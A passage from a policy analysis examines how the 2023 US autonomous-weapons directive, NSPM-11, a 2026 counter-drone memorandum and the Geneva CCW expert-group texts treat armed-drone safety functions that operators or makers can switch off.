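Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. A drone with an interlock that waits for the operator's consent, and a menu item that lifts it, has such a mode even if no unit ever uses it, so it needs the review. A drone whose interlock soldiers bypass with their own software is different, because the maker never intended that mode. In that case, the directive requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies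 an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption without specific approval. This provision applies more clearly than any other in the directive to safety functions that people disable in the field.

Another exemption covers certain weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming objects. They qualify only if an operator supervises them and can stop them, so disabling the abort command removes the basis for the exemption.

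A modified autonomous weapon needs a new review if the change takes it outside the earlier approval. The directive lists changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, but not to safety settings. Adding vans to a target list is clearly a change of target, and moving a geofence from open sea to a port is clearly a change of environment. Turning off collision avoidance doesn't fit any of the listed categories well. But before the weapon is fielded, officials must also check that someone is monitoring changes in how people use it, and that monitoring should detect when most crews switch off a function.

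The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the rules on testing and interfaces. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department must now notify Congress of any waiver, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

| Function off on an armed drone | What the 2023 directive requires | What it leaves open |
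|---|---|---|
| Interlock that waits for consent | Usually senior approval, if the drone then selects its own targets | How hard the interlock must be to lift |
| Geofence or time limit | An end to the attack, or new operator input, if the drone can't stay within the intended limits | Who may change the limits during a mission |
| Abort command | Senior approval for defensive weapons that were exempt because an operator could stop them | Whether other autonomous weapons need one, which is up to the reviewers |
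| Collision avoidance | Only general duties on safety, testing and use | Whether and when it may be off |
| Self-destruction | Only the same general duties | What happens to a live warhead on the ground, since unexploded ordnance is outside the directive |

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, 90 days after the president signed the memorandum. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from. The Pentagon does sometimes revise policy without announcing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine this way, which envisages systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. But the law requires the department to notify the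 defence committees in Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, so it could not legally hide a revision from them for longer than that.

NSPM-11 also deals with safety functions that a manufacturer controls. It requires the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their people depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and this extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

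The memorandum should not affect a minimum arming distance that the factory builds into a fuze, because the company has no power over it after delivery. If AI runs the drone, the memorandum forbids a remote lock like DJI's old one, which kept a drone on the ground until the company approved an unlocking request. It would also forbid an update that quietly replaces a block with a warning, at least if that counts as a material modification. That ban would make drones safer for an armed force that relies on a manufacturer's limit.

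The difficult case is a company that discovers a fault, such as a software update that makes warheads arm too early, and wants to ground every drone at once. The phrase about the government's knowledge and approval comes after "materially modify" and may apply only to that. If so, the company is not allowed to hold a remote off-switch even with permission. If the phrase applies to the whole list, the government could agree to one in advance. A contract could avoid the problem by requiring the company to warn the armed forces immediately and leaving them to ground the drones, though this would take somewhat longer.

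Companies that restrict what customers may do with their AI face a similar question. A contract term that requires human confirmation of every target doesn't disable anything by itself, but a company that enforced it by cutting off the service would be preventing use. The memorandum names no company, but the Congressional Research Service has written a separate paper on a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

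The memorandum doesn't restrict which safety functions the armed forces may switch off. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", defined as being open to monitoring and corrective action. An abort command and a menu item that lifts a geofence both meet that definition. The memorandum therefore gives the military control of switches that makers used to control, without adding any rule on how the military should use them.

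Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected a week after the signing. In his letter to the Secretary of War, Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update could weaken testing and review and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that allies might then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace. In his view, this would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June.

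Gallego's argument about provoked accidents is the strongest part of the letter. An enemy who can shift a geofence with false satellite signals needs to make only one drone hit a friendly village. His fear of weaker testing is more speculative, because NSPM-11 itself calls for rigorous testing and verification, and nobody outside the government has seen the new text. He asks about harm in general, but not about who may disable a safety function or whether the drone records that someone has done so.

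Others want the update to widen or sharpen the directive's definitions. CSIS argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. That would matter for switching off safety functions, because changing one target limit in a command system can affect 40 drones without altering any drone's own settings. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes smaller changes, mainly to keep the definitions workable for new platforms and different kinds of target group.

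### What counts as a material change

The counter-drone memorandum of autumn 2026 shows how US policy may come to treat changed settings. Under the announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the services may not repeat a weapon's safety review if the system, its configuration and its intended use are unchanged, unless "a material change creates a new risk". The announcement doesn't define "material".

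Whether the ban on repeat reviews applies depends first on what "configuration" covers. If it includes the settings, an interceptor drone with its avoidance of friendly aircraft switched off is no longer in the same configuration, and the ban doesn't apply to it. If it means only the hardware and the software version, the drone counts as unchanged, and whether the ban applies depends on whether someone calls the setting a material change. The wording also seems to require that the change be material and that it create a new risk. If "new" means a different kind of risk, a change that makes a known risk ten times as likely might not meet that requirement.

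A workable definition would cover any change to something the earlier review relied on. Moving an interceptor's control link to another frequency probably doesn't matter for weapons safety, unless the reviewers had cleared the fuze only against certain radio signals. Turning off its avoidance of friendly aircraft matters if the reviewers relied on it to protect a police helicopter. Raising a 2 kg interceptor's top speed from 30 to 45 m/s affects safety as well as performance, because a drone that misses its target and hits the ground at top speed would do so with 2,025 joules of energy instead of 900. Using it at an airport instead of a desert base changes the use case even if its settings stay the same.

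The memorandum also gives officials reasons to decide that a change is not material. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force. If an approval takes more than 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version, dated 5 November, changed which lawyers handle the legal reviews, which should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need.

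There is a good case for speed, since an unprotected base is also at risk, and the memorandum doesn't authorise compromises to safety. But many automatic counter-drone weapons are also exempt from senior review under the 2023 directive, because they defend a base against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. A safety setting on these weapons could therefore be changed without either check. The directive still requires changes to the system to be tested, but that requirement doesn't cover the use of a switch that was there from the start.

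The Pentagon is setting up a single command for drones. Its planners aim for a first working capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Because the command would integrate drones across the services, it would be a natural place to write one set of rules on who may change which setting, but no announcement so far has mentioned such rules.

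### The December 2025 draft in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that includes the 1996 mines protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to agree on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

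The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its draft of 18 December 2025, contains more about safety functions than the US directive does. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. It should also be possible to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", and/or the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.

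The words "and/or" would let a state choose whichever is cheaper, timely deactivation or self-destruction. A Russian V2U drone without a receiver can't obey an abort command, but a timer that destroys it after an hour would satisfy this measure. Timely deactivation protects someone who walks into view just before impact, while self-destruction protects people who might find the wreck. The draft also sets no failure rate, unlike the mines protocol, and asks only that weapons "incorporate" a mechanism. Under a literal reading, a drone whose self-destruct function is fitted but switched off would comply.

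Another measure would prevent the system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. It covers only changes made by the software. If technicians load a file that removes the geofence from 40 drones, the measure is satisfied because a human has intervened. Read literally, it is also satisfied when an operator changes the parameters by picking the wrong menu item.

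Several parts of the draft are relevant to people who disable safety functions, though none deals with them directly. One calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets, or its anticipated effects. Removing a geofence changes the anticipated effects, so the provision would apply if a changed setting counts as a modification. The draft would also prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. A soldier who launches a drone wrongly believing that its geofence is on can't properly anticipate its effects. Other provisions call for understandable interfaces, training, and investigation of incidents that may have broken the law, but none requires a record of who changed a setting.

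### What the states adopted in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a shorter draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript, records his explanations. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. He had also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" throughout, for clarity. That may help lawyers, but somebody still has to decide which changes are material, as with the counter-drone memorandum.

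A smaller edit may matter more for safety switches. The December draft called on states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. The chair thought understanding was hard to guarantee, so the new text calls for these things to be understandable. If an armed force described a geofence setting correctly in a manual but never told the soldier launching the drone about it, it might meet the new wording but not the old.

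The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the central phrase had by then changed from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and Greece accepted the new wording although it preferred the earlier version. Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful", which campaigners had used since 2013.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. This covers more systems than the US definition. If a drone's menu can turn off the interlock that requires consent, but its maker describes that as a test setting for the workshop, the maker can argue under the US directive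 that the drone has no intended autonomous mode. On the chair's understanding, the drone is capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself, so it seems to count as an autonomous weapon even when the interlock is on. It is less clear whether a drone counts if it would first need new software, since new software could make almost any armed drone autonomous.

The chair's account of a "specific group of targets" is close to the American definition. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group, such as a particular formation, themselves. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

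The text under discussion that evening kept the bar on a system changing its own mission parameters, as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye said it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This is sensible for collision avoidance, because a drone shouldn't need anyone's permission to fly round a mast, but it could also make the rule meaningless. If a mission file authorises the drone to extend its search area whenever it has battery left, the extension is within the authorised parameters, and the commander's approval of the original area sets no real limit.

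Türkiye also understood the paragraph on legal reviews to mean that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the main review duty. On that reading, the elements don't give a state outside the protocol any new duty to review a changed weapon, regardless of who changed it.

The other measures may not have come through unchanged. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later. The chair's summary in that transcript mentions measures for exercising control and reducing risk but does not list them. For timely deactivation, or limits on area and duration,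 the text to quote is therefore the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, rather than the December draft.

### The November mandate and the dispute over a treaty

The adopted report left the next step to the treaty's review conference, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) listed for 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and left its legal force undecided, so a finished text is unlikely before late 2028 and could still be a political declaration. This mandate goes further than continued discussion, which Austria had warned would settle nothing, but falls short of the mandate to negotiate a protocol that Austria wanted.

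Russia, the United States and others oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. A 2018 US paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, also argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Russia made a similar claim at the preparatory meeting. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form, and it wanted the talks to stay within the convention. Under Russia's approach, each state would still decide for itself whether a crew may switch off a geofence.

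Türkiye joined the consensus on condition that the elements create no new obligations, and it opposes using them as a step towards a treaty. Its objection to a standard of constant direct control is reasonable, because hardly any guided weapon would meet one. But most of the measures in the December draft, such as time limits and perimeters, didn't require constant control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that go further than the adopted elements. In a working paper for the final session, it asked states to keep those elements and add two restrictions (ICRC, 2026). One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian truck carrying ammunition is a military objective because of its use, so software could no longer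 attack it on its own. The second restriction would suit the technology fairly well, since a camera can recognise the shape of a tank but seldom what is inside a truck. It would also make target lists easier to judge, because a list that included propane tanks at petrol stations would break the rule whatever their claimed use.

By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 parties, which would be enough in a vote but not under consensus. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so one or two powerful states can't block a resolution there, and its disarmament committee voted on autonomous weapons again in October 2026. But such resolutions aren't binding, and the states that field the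 most drones could ignore a treaty negotiated without them.

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how much to give up for consensus. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that in March Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. In September Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for continuing, while France and Portugal were content with it and reminded the others that it was not a treaty.

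The experts could probably add a rule on changes made by people without reopening these disputes, since none of them is about switching off safety functions. They could extend the ban on changing mission parameters to people who lack the authority to do so, and ask states to record the changes that authorised people make. Türkiye's concern about navigation wouldn't arise, because the rule would cover people's decisions and not the software's. Verification would be harder, because inspectors can see from the outside that a drone has no antenna but can't see its software settings, and a state could load a different mission file soon after they left.
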